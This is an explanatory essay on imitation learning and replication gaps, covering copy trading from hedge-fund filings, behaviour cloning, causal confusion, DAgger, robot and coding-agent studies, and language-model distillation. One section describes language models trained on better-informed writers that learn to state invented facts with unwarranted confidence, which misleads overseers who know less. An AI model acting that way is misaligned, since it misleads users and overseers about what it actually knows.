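If the hidden third of a portfolio beats the rest by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points a year, someone who copies only the visible part trails the whole portfolio by about 1.7 to 2.5 points a year. Few copiers would lose this much, because only about 3.4% of hedge funds hid any holdings in an average quarter.

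The hidden stocks were often ones where private information is valuable. About 7.5% were in companies that had recently received a takeover bid, compared with 4.1% of the disclosed stocks. The hidden stocks also tended to be in smaller companies that fewer analysts followed. Funds took an average of 2.6 quarters to build a hidden position to its largest size, compared with 0.9 quarters for a disclosed one, so many funds were still buying when the original filing came out.

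The SEC's refusals provide a further test because they force a fund to disclose earlier than it wanted. When the SEC refused quickly, the stocks rose about 1.2% more than expected over the eleven days around the disclosure. Stocks that funds disclosed voluntarily after a similar delay showed no significant change. Copiers could have bought the stocks in both cases, so copying alone doesn't explain the difference. The forced disclosures probably contained information that prices did not yet reflect.

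Aragon, Hertzel and Shi (2013), in *Why Do Hedge Funds Avoid Disclosure?*, also found that confidential positions earned positive abnormal returns while they remained secret. Managers in their sample were more likely to hide positions that are hard to trade, which other investors can more easily front-run. A manager may therefore hide a stock to protect information, to avoid pushing up its price, or both.

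*Does Secrecy Signal Skill?* examines hedge funds that disclose little to their own investors. They did not outperform more open funds and did worse than similar funds during the financial crisis, so a copier can't find good managers simply by looking for secretive ones.

Readers of a public filing can also mistake a hidden holding for a sale. In August 1997, Berkshire Hathaway's public filing omitted its 8% stake in the bank Wells Fargo, which it had reported confidentially. Wells Fargo's shares fell 5.8% within an hour. Ten years later, the hedge fund firm D. E. Shaw filed a blank form and asked the SEC to keep its whole portfolio confidential, partly because of copycats. The SEC refused, and the firm had to list 3,991 positions worth \$79 billion.

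### Hedges that never appear

Confidential holdings reach the public eventually, but a 13F filing never includes short positions. The SEC also tells managers not to subtract short positions from the shares they own. A manager who owns 100,000 shares of a company and has sold another 100,000 short neither gains nor loses when the price moves, but the filing shows a holding of 100,000 shares.

Options also cause confusion. Managers report the options they have bought but not those they have written (sold to someone else). A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. The filing lists the put under the name of the underlying share, with the word "PUT" in one column. Software that overlooks that column would treat protection against a fall in the share as a reason to buy it.

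The visible part of a hedged trade can even carry the opposite risk from the whole. Suppose a manager who expects airline shares to fall sells \$150 million of weak airlines short and, in case she is wrong, buys \$100 million of strong ones. Her filing shows only the purchase, so a copier buys the same \$100 million of shares.

| Airline shares | Hidden short | Visible holding | Manager's total | Copier's total |
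|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 20% | +\$30 million | −\$20 million | +\$10 million | −\$20 million |
| Rise 20% | −\$30 million | +\$20 million | −\$10 million | +\$20 million |

The copier has bought exactly what the manager bought, but loses money when she makes it.

Copying can fail in a similar way in takeovers. Suppose a company offers one of its own shares, worth \$50, for each share of a target that trades at \$47. A manager buys a target share and sells one of the buyer's shares short. If the deal goes through, she makes \$3 whatever happens to the buyer's share price. For example, if that price falls to \$40 before the deal closes, she loses \$7 on the target share but gains \$10 on the short sale. A copier who bought only the target share loses \$7.

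The filings can't show how often this happens. Agarwal and colleagues found that hedge funds reported few options, and that the hidden stocks still did better when the researchers excluded companies in which a fund had reported options. They couldn't check for short sales, so some of the stocks in their study may have been one side of a hedged trade.

### The two-door problem

A record can also contain every action an expert took but not the information the expert used to choose it. Suppose an expert can see which of two doors has a prize behind it, and scores 1 each round by opening that door. The prize is behind each door equally often, so the expert opens each door half the time. A behaviour clone that can't see the prize learns from a million of these rounds to open each door half the time, and scores 0.5 on average.

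Now suppose players can also look behind the doors before they choose, which lowers their score by 0.1. A student who looked would score 0.9. But the expert never looks, because it already knows where the prize is, so the clone never looks either, however many demonstrations it learns from.

Of the 0.5 replication gap, only 0.1 is performance lost to getting the missing information. The other 0.4 comes from imitating an agent that never needed to get it.

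A copier who watches the expert live avoids this problem because opening the same door also wins the prize. Similarly, a copy trader who receives every trade in time can benefit from the leader's information without knowing what it is. Hidden holdings and short sales hurt this trader because actions that aren't shown can't be copied. Missing reasons matter once the copier has to decide something alone, such as whether to keep a stock after the leader stops reporting. An investor who studies a manager's old trades to find a rule for new ones has the same problem as the clone.

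#### Averaging over what the student cannot see

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved a general version of the clone's result. Let $s$ be the full situation, which the teacher sees, and $o$ the part of it that the student sees. A student that imitates perfectly ends up with the policy

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \mid o\right]$$

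The right side averages the teacher's policy over all the situations that look the same to the student. With two doors, the teacher always goes left in half of these situations and always goes right in the other half, so the student goes left half the time. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. The replication gap, by contrast, is the difference in how well the teacher and student perform.

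Averaging the teacher's choices can be worse for the student than ignoring them. In another of their examples, one of four doors has a combination lock and always pays 1. Of the three unlocked doors, one pays 2 and the other two each cost the player 2. The teacher knows which door pays 2 and always opens it. The student doesn't know, so it learns to pick one of the three unlocked doors at random, for an average of −0.67, although it could earn 1 by learning the combination.

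In experiments with this game, the best imitation-only methods scored −0.59. Learning from rewards alone scored 0, because a student that tries combinations at random almost never finds the right one.

A better-informed teacher can also produce a worse student. Weihs and colleagues trained students to find a goal on a grid, using teachers that could see different distances. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher could see only as far as they could. They did much worse when the teacher could see even a little farther, although the largest gaps did not always produce the worst students.

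Their remedy is to have the student imitate the teacher only where imitation can work. A second network tries to predict the teacher's action from what the student sees. When the prediction is close to the teacher's action, the student imitates the teacher. Otherwise, it learns mainly from rewards. In the two-door game, the second network couldn't predict which door the expert would open, so the student would learn from its score and could discover that looking raises it.

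This method solved the game with the combination lock, scoring 1. In simulated homes, it reached a given location 88% of the time, compared with 77% for imitation alone and 79% for rewards alone. It found a given object 30% of the time, more often than imitation alone (14%) but slightly less often than rewards alone (32%). Most of the tests involved navigation, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

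#### Which hidden causes matter

A student can sometimes match the expert without having all the expert's information. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when missing information prevents this. Their main example is a model that learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver could see.

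In a simplified version, every quantity is 0 or 1, and the right action depends on both the tail light and what the drone recorded. The driver always scores 1. The clone scores 0.5, because the light is on half the time whatever the footage shows. Unlike the player with two doors, the clone has no way to look at what it's missing, and no other policy available to it would do better.

They proved that an imitator is guaranteed to match the expert if and only if what it sees accounts for every connection between the expert's action and the result, apart from the action's own effect. The tail light breaks this condition because it influences both what the driver does and whether that action is right. When the condition fails, the details of a particular dataset may still make imitation possible.

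A hidden cause that affects only the agent's action does not harm the copier. For example, someone who learns a rule from a fund manager's trades loses nothing by not knowing that the manager sold a stock to repay a client. But not knowing about a problem in the company's accounts can hurt the copier, because the problem affects both the manager's decision and the stock's later price.

### Causal confusion

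Adding information to the record can make a clone worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive from the same demonstrations. One model's input shows the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other's input shows only the road. Both learn to predict the driver's actions well, but only the model without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

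The mistake is easy to make because people brake for more than an instant. Suppose a driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames of video out of every 200. A model that repeats the action from the previous frame is wrong only twice, when the braking starts and when it stops, so it is 99% accurate. When the model drives the car itself, it starts without braking and keeps repeating that action, so it never brakes.

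In the two-door game, the student lacked the information it needed. Here the model can see the pedestrian, but it relies on the brake light because the light is an easier way to predict the driver's action. This error is called causal confusion because the model treats an effect of braking as its cause.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same problem in several simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the clone's input. In Pong, this clone predicted the expert's moves better than a clone without that addition, but scored lower when it played.

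They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in a video game. A model that saw the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that did not. But when it drove, it covered about half as much distance as the other model and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although the number of collisions varied widely. Testing the models only on recorded data would therefore have led a developer to choose the worse driver.

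As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs the expert actually responds to. They train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then pick a subset by letting the network act or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. For example, the expert would keep driving if someone switched on the brake light while the road was clear, but recordings of ordinary driving contain no such case.

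Causal confusion remains a problem for robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving models that stay stopped because they have learned that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that respond to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. It calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", because no fix for one case has been shown to work for another. Some researchers instead attribute the failures to feedback, because a clone's actions change what it sees next.

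### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Suppose the two-door game lasts ten rounds and the prize stays behind the same door. An expert who opens the left door in round one opens it in every later round, so a clone that can see the earlier rounds learns to repeat the first choice.

This would be a good rule if the expert had made the first choice, because the expert knew where the prize was. The clone picked its first door at random:

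$$P(\text{prize left} \mid \text{expert opened left}) = 1$$

$$P(\text{prize left} \mid \text{clone opened left}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The clone has learned only the first probability and applies it to its own choice. In the language of causal inference, it treats an intervention (an action it introduced itself) as an observation of what an informed expert did. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls this causal delusion (also known as self-delusion) and credits Ortega and colleagues (2021) with modelling the hidden information behind it.

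How much worse the clone does than the expert depends on what it could have learned during the game. If players learn the results only at the end, the clone averages 5 points out of 10, and no other way of guessing would do better. But if they learn after each round whether they have won, a sensible player would average 9.5 by switching doors after a first-round loss. The clone may not switch, because the expert never lost and so the demonstrations include no examples of what to do after a loss.

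Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about such games in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They studied tasks in which the student learns more about the hidden context over time. On-policy training, in which the student practises on situations produced by its own actions, can teach it to recover from early mistakes. In the ten-round game, the student would sometimes open the wrong door during practice and could learn to switch. Behaviour cloning instead treats the student's past mistakes as if the expert had made them, which often leads the student to repeat them.

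This solution works only if the context eventually becomes clear. In the simplified highway example, the footage never shows the tail light, so practice would not help.

History can help with a different kind of hidden cause, random disturbances that neither the expert nor the student could see. Such a disturbance can make an action and a situation appear related when neither caused the other. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes these disturbances from information that only the expert had. Its method uses earlier parts of the demonstration, which a later disturbance can't have affected, to separate the real relationship from the accidental one. The method did better than other causal methods in simulated control tasks.

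### Learning to invent facts

The context hidden from a language model trained on written answers includes what the writer knew. Suppose the training data contains a question about where an obscure chemist was born, followed by the correct town. The writer knew the answer or looked it up, but the model has never encountered it. The model may memorise this fact, but it may also learn to name a plausible town whenever someone asks where a person was born.

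This resembles the game with the combination lock. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. A writer who knows every answer scores 1 each time and never says "I don't know". If the student can only narrow the answer to a new question down to ten equally likely towns, imitating the writer's confidence and picking one scores −0.8 on average, whereas admitting ignorance would score 0. A reader who doesn't know the answer can't tell the two apart by their confidence, since the writer and the student sound equally sure. Overseers who know less than the model they judge face the same difficulty.

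Conversely, if the writer says "I don't know" to a question the student could have answered, the student learns to withhold something it knows. In both cases, the right response depends on what the student knows, but the example reflects what the writer knows. A record of the writer's reasoning or sources would supply some of the missing context.

Self-delusion could make an invented fact worse. When informed people write the name of a town, they usually have a reason to, and their next sentences fit that town. A model that has guessed the town may continue as if the guess were informed, adding a school and a street.

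Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether training a language model on unfamiliar facts leads it to make things up. They trained the model on questions and answers and varied how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than those that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Stopping the training early avoided much of this increase in errors.

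These results fit a model that had learned to answer without the relevant knowledge, but it may also have lost some of its earlier knowledge. The model is several generations old, so the effect may differ in size in current models.

The 2026 experiment on overconfidence by Zhang, Peng and colleagues is closer to the two-door game, because the teacher and student were the same model and differed only in the information they were given. On questions about software tools, the student became almost equally confident in all its answers because it learned from a teacher that had information it lacked. The experiment did not test for invented facts. Accuracy on science questions improved, which suggests that imitating a better-informed teacher can still be worthwhile.

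## Errors that take the copier into unfamiliar situations

A clone can have all the information the expert had, predict the expert's actions almost perfectly and still fail when it acts alone. Suppose a skilled driver stays in the middle of the lane throughout a recording. A model trained on the recording steers slightly too far to the right and ends up near the edge of the road. The driver never went near the edge, so the recording has no example of steering back. The model has to guess its next action, and a bad guess takes it further from the situations in the recording.

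Tests on recorded data miss this problem because they include only situations the expert got into. Researchers call the difference between the situations in training and those in use covariate shift.

### How the cost grows with the length of the task

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much these errors can reduce performance. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone would choose a different action from the expert in the situations the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all steps.

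Until its first mistake, the clone is where the expert would have been. The probability that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. In the worst case, the clone never recovers and every step from the mistake onwards costs 1. The expected extra cost over the whole task is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t) \le T(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T) = T^2\varepsilon$$

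With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. That is the largest possible total penalty for the task, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure. The table compares the bound with the expected extra penalty when a mistake is equally likely at every step.

| Error rate | Steps | Each mistake affects one step | The clone never recovers | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
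| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the cost if the clone can't recover.

This happens in some real prediction problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model uses each prediction as the input for the next. A model that is wrong 1% of the time when given correct inputs would make about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions.

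If a single mistake ruins the task, a model with accuracy $p$ per step completes a $T$-step task with probability $p^T$. Its chance of success falls to half at $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. It also reports that language models' accuracy changes over a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

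### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It gives the student examples from the situations its own mistakes lead to:

1. Train a first student on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new student on everything.
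5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the student that performs best.

In the driving example, the first student drifts towards the edge of the road. The expert says to steer left there, and the next student learns to do so.

Ross and colleagues proved a better bound for a student trained this way. Suppose one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. Compare a run in which the student controls the first 10 steps and the expert the rest with a run in which the student controls the first 11. The two differ only in who chooses the eleventh action, so the total cost of the second is at most $u$ higher, and only if the student chooses wrongly. Adding up these differences over all $T$ steps gives an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$.

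If the expert can recover from any mistake with a penalty of at most 5, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps now adds at most 5 to the total penalty instead of 100. But $\varepsilon$ is now the student's error rate in the situations the student reaches, which may be harder than those the expert reaches. DAgger is designed to reduce errors in these situations. The bound also helps little if a mistake is irreversible, such as driving a car over a cliff, because $u$ is then as large as the number of steps left.

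DAgger requires much more of the expert than cloning does. The expert has to remain available throughout training and say what to do in situations it would never have got into itself, so an archive of old drives or trades isn't enough. The unreliable student also has to act during training, which is harmless in a video game but not on a road. DAgger can reduce this problem by having the expert choose some of the actions in the early rounds.

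### When a longer task carries no extra penalty

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead asked how well a clone performs after training on $n$ complete demonstrations. They studied cloning with log loss, the usual objective of making the recorded actions as probable as possible.

They proved that, under certain conditions, the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

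$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, and $M$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. The number of steps does not appear.

Suppose training chooses among 1,000 fixed rules, one of which is the expert's, and there are 1,000 demonstrations. If a rule would depart from the expert somewhere in more than 1% of runs, the probability that it matches every demonstration is less than $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. The chance that any such rule matches them all is at most about 4%. A rule that fits all the demonstrations will therefore very probably match the expert from start to finish in at least 99% of runs, whether each has 100 steps or 10,000. This holds for long runs because the demonstrations are longer too, so a rule that departs from the expert has more chances to do so in them.

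If finishing the task earns a reward of 1, this clone loses at most 0.01 on average, however long the task is. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R$ equals $T$, and the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task, but not to its square.

This result doesn't contradict the older bound, and it holds only under several conditions. Training must be able to produce the expert's policy. If the closest available policy still makes mistakes, the length of the task can still multiply the loss they cause. The clone must also use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If it had to learn a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth could return. The expert must also always choose the same action in the same situation. When its choices are partly random and every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$.

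Foster and colleagues also proved that no method, even one that asks the expert questions during training, can improve on their result for every set of policies. Asking questions can still help in some cases, such as when the expert's first action is hard to imitate but a wrong first action is easy to correct.

The experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, longer runs did not increase the share of the expert's reward that clones lost. But in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, clones did worse on longer sequences. The researchers attribute this to the expert's policy, which has to be more complex for longer sequences.

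### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The guarantee from Foster and colleagues depends on the clone choosing exactly the expert's action throughout most runs. A clone can do this when the actions are chess moves or tokens. But a model that predicts a steering angle will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree, even after excellent training. None of its runs will match the expert's exactly, so the guarantee is useless for this kind of model.

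*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these tiny errors can grow exponentially. In the worst case, the clone's error when it acts for $T$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the error it could achieve on the expert's situations, until the clone's error reaches a ceiling. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

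The result is surprising because it holds even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance fade by themselves. A simplified example shows how a clone can undo this stability. Let $x$ be the distance from the intended path and $u$ the clone's correction, with

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$$

The expert never leaves the path, so the demonstrations contain only zero deviation ($x=0$) and zero action ($u=0$), and don't show how to respond to a deviation. If the clone does nothing, any deviation halves at each step. If it happens to respond with $u = 0.55x$, the deviation grows by 5% a step, so a deviation of 0.001 reaches 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200.

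The clone in this example could do nothing, but Simchowitz and colleagues constructed problems in which a clone that does nothing fails to imitate the expert. The clone faces one of two possible systems and can't tell which from the demonstrations. The expert's policy for each system would make the other unstable. A clone that imitates the expert well in the recorded situations therefore risks making the real system unstable.

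The difference between the two theoretical results depends mostly on whether the clone can match the expert's actions exactly. A model too simple to represent the expert doesn't explain it, because both results allow training to choose the expert's own policy. Rounding steering angles to a fixed list would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could then grow in the same way.

The exponential result also depends on the clone being trained without information about how the system works and having a simple policy, meaning one that responds smoothly to the current situation alone and has the same randomness, if any, everywhere. Many robot models don't fit this description. Some use action chunking, where the model chooses several actions at once and carries them out before reacting again. Others use diffusion models, whose randomness can vary with the situation. In a simulation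 of a hard case, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion model did better than ordinary cloning and that chunking improved it further, but that over a long run doing nothing beat every learned policy.

More varied demonstrations can also keep errors from growing. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording. The demonstrations then show how the expert returns to its path, and nobody has to consult the expert again after each round of training.

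These are worst-case results, and many robot tasks are easier. The walking task that Foster and colleagues tested has continuous actions, yet longer runs did not increase the clone's relative loss. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) similarly found that compounding errors only partly explained why robots often do better when they carry out several actions before reacting. These errors mattered most when there were just 100 demonstrations. Otherwise, whether the expert's actions depended on earlier events mattered more.

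### Measurements on robots

Park, Rasyad and colleagues (2026), in *DreamVLA*, compared cloning with a form of DAgger on a simulated humanoid robot. Their student saw through the robot's camera, while the expert had full information about the simulation. When the student failed, the researchers returned the simulation to a random moment in the failed attempt and let the expert continue from there. They added the expert's successful recoveries to the training data. Both methods used 800 recorded runs, and each student attempted each task 100 times:

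| Task | Cloning | Three rounds of DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0% | 54% |
| Open a drawer | 54% | 60% |
| Press a button | 57% | 69% |
| Walk to an object and pick it up | 0% | 18% |

The improvements on the drawer and the button could be chance, but those on the other two tasks are too large to be. Because the amount of data was the same, the gains must come from what the data contained. A clean demonstration of a successful grasp doesn't show what to do after the robot closes its hand slightly too early or late.

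More demonstrations of the same kind may not help much. *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) tested a two-armed robot on inserting a peg, a task with many stages. The robot failed all 30 attempts whether it had learned from 50 human demonstrations or 300. On clearing a table, going from 100 to 300 demonstrations raised its success rate from 20% to 30%. These failures may have other causes besides compounding errors. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) made a more direct comparison. On all four tasks tested, corrections in situations the student itself reached worked better than an equal number of extra demonstration episodes.

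Recordings of robots rarely show them recovering from errors. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a recovery in only 3.7% of a sample of recordings from DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. This lack is especially serious in long tasks. The winning entry in a 2025 competition for household robots, described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), had to learn tasks lasting thousands of steps from successful demonstrations alone.

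To fill this gap, Hu and colleagues had a person take control whenever a real two-armed robot was about to fail. The person first moved the robot back to a familiar position and then completed the current stage of the task. Moving back undoes some progress, but it teaches the robot to try again, which is often easier to learn than continuing from an awkward position.

Hu and colleagues had a robot hang a shirt in five stages, from taking the hanger off the rack to putting it back with the shirt on. With five hours of data, the robot completed all five stages in 78.3% of 60 attempts. An earlier system reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations. The two systems used different robots and models, so this comparison may overstate or understate the method's benefit. When Hu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary demonstrations on this task, it needed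 at most half as much data.

### Measurements on coding agents

A coding agent can take dozens of turns to fix a bug, and each turn adds to the text it reads before choosing the next. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far agents trained to imitate a teacher drifted from it on tasks of up to 80 turns. They converted the history of each run into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the students' histories with the teacher's at every turn. The difference fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, then rose more slowly.

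This shows covariate shift but not how much it harms the student, since an agent can reach a correct solution by a different route. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also tested a remedy. They let the student work for up to 30 turns, had the teacher take over, and kept the runs that ended in a working fix. In one run, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without finding it. The teacher then found and fixed it, providing an example of how to recover from a poor start.

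The larger of the two students, with 32 billion parameters, fixed 31.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, before this training. Training on 3,000 complete teacher runs raised that to 36.0%. Training instead on slightly less data, 2,000 teacher runs and 961 corrected ones, raised it to 40.0%, which is 20 more bugs than with teacher runs alone.

The improvement depended on training the student only on the teacher's part of each corrected run. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the student on its own turns, it fixed just 31.8%, probably because it was learning to repeat its mistakes.

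Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used a version closer to the original method. The student and teacher took turns at random, with the student acting more often as training went on. The teacher supplied its preferred action at every turn, no matter which of them acted. On 466 of the same software problems, two small students achieved these success rates:

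| Student | Before training | Cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 11.2% | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 7.7% | 23.4% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student's token probabilities differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With cloning, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.13, so the student was becoming less like its teacher in the situations it would face, even though it was still training on the teacher's actions. With DAgger, the difference stayed near 0.10.

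In both studies, cloning produced much of the improvement, and corrections added another 4 to 6 percentage points. The students were far weaker than today's best coding agents, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for stronger models.

### Missed trades in copy trading

A copier who misses a trade also ends up in a situation the leader was never in. Suppose a leader has a fifth of her money in one oil company, then sells those shares and puts the money into another oil company. If the copier's sale fails but his purchase goes through, he has two-fifths of his money in oil. Her later trades won't correct this, because she has no shares in the first company left to sell.

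A copier who rebuilds the whole portfolio from each new disclosure would correct the error at the next update. One who repeats individual trades has to notice the error and decide alone what to do, like the cloned driver at the edge of the road. But while the driver's first mistake makes further mistakes more likely, the copier's error may last for months without causing new ones, because he can still repeat the leader's next trade correctly if he has enough cash.

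## Distilling a stronger language model from its text

A developer who can't run a stronger model (the teacher) can still send it questions, save its answers and train another model (the student) on them. In the first careful tests, students picked up the teacher's style but little of its ability. Two years later, students trained on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers came much closer to the teacher's ability.

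### The imitation study of 2023

In early 2023, several groups trained open models on text from ChatGPT and reported that the models nearly matched it. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, rated it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), first released in May 2023.

They started from three base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, all trained only to predict text. Their main training set combined about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

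About 70 paid raters compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's about 70% of the time.

The students did much worse on tests with known answers. The table shows how the largest one did on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects covered by Wikipedia:

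| Model | Accuracy | Gap to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 11 points |
| Student trained on the broad mix of conversations | 15% | 16 points |
| Student trained on 6,000 examples resembling the test | 27% | 4 points |
| ChatGPT | 31% | – |

Training on the broad mix widened the replication gap. It didn't improve scores on general knowledge, programming or math word problems, and adding more of the same data didn't help.

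The student copied ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time and the student 81%, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for the student, the same as ChatGPT's. Raters without expert knowledge could easily mistake this confidence for accuracy, and GPT-4 showed a similar pattern when the researchers used it as a judge.

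Gudibande and colleagues concluded that modest extra training mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. They also warned that a student model trained to copy the outputs of a more knowledgeable teacher may learn to guess.

The student trained on the narrow set of questions is an exception. With only 6,000 examples, it closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the base model and ChatGPT. A teacher's text could therefore transfer a specific ability, even though a broad sample of conversations did not transfer ChatGPT's abilities in general.

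### Training on the teacher's reasoning

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a language model writes before its final answer. On a hard problem it can run to thousands of tokens of calculations, checks and abandoned attempts. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the trace and $y$ the answer, the probability that the teacher gives a particular answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$$

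A student trained only on answers has to learn the left side directly, going from question to answer in one step. A student trained on traces learns the two parts on the right. It learns to write out the reasoning in small steps and then to extract the answer from it, which is usually easy.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tests this approach. The company DeepSeek had trained R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It then trained several smaller models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. For comparison, it took the original version of one of these smaller models, Qwen2.5-32B, and trained it by reinforcement learning instead, for more than 10,000 steps.

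| Test | R1 | 32B model distilled from R1 | 32B model trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500 (math) | 97.3% | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 40.2% |

The distilled model did better than the directly trained one on every test. Its replication gap was only 3 to 9 points, although it had about a twentieth of R1's parameters. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning after distillation and expected adding it to raise the scores substantially.

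The comparison excludes the cost of training the teacher, R1, which DeepSeek had already paid. Distillation was the better choice for a developer who already had a strong teacher, but someone still had to train that teacher another way.

Even a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that does not write long traces. On the science questions, though, the student scored 33.8%, GPT-4o scored 49.9%, and guessing would have scored 25%. This fits the 2023 finding about knowledge. A small student can learn from traces how to work through a math problem, but the traces may not supply the facts it needs to answer a chemistry question.

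These results overturned the earlier pessimism about problem solving, but the traces were not the only change since 2023. The base models were stronger, much of the training data consisted of problems like those in the tests, and there was far more data. If the 800,000 examples averaged 1,300 tokens each, they came to more than a billion tokens, nearly seven times the largest amount in the 2023 study.

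Traces may also help because they include recoveries from mistakes, which recordings of robots and drivers usually lack. R1 often stops to check a step and tries another approach.

### When a stronger teacher produces a weaker student

A better teacher sometimes produces a worse student, especially when the student is small. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500. They compared long traces with short ones, and traces from a teacher with 72 billion parameters with those from a teacher with 3 billion. The table shows the average scores of the six Qwen students on five math tests:

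| Student's parameters | Short traces | Long traces | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
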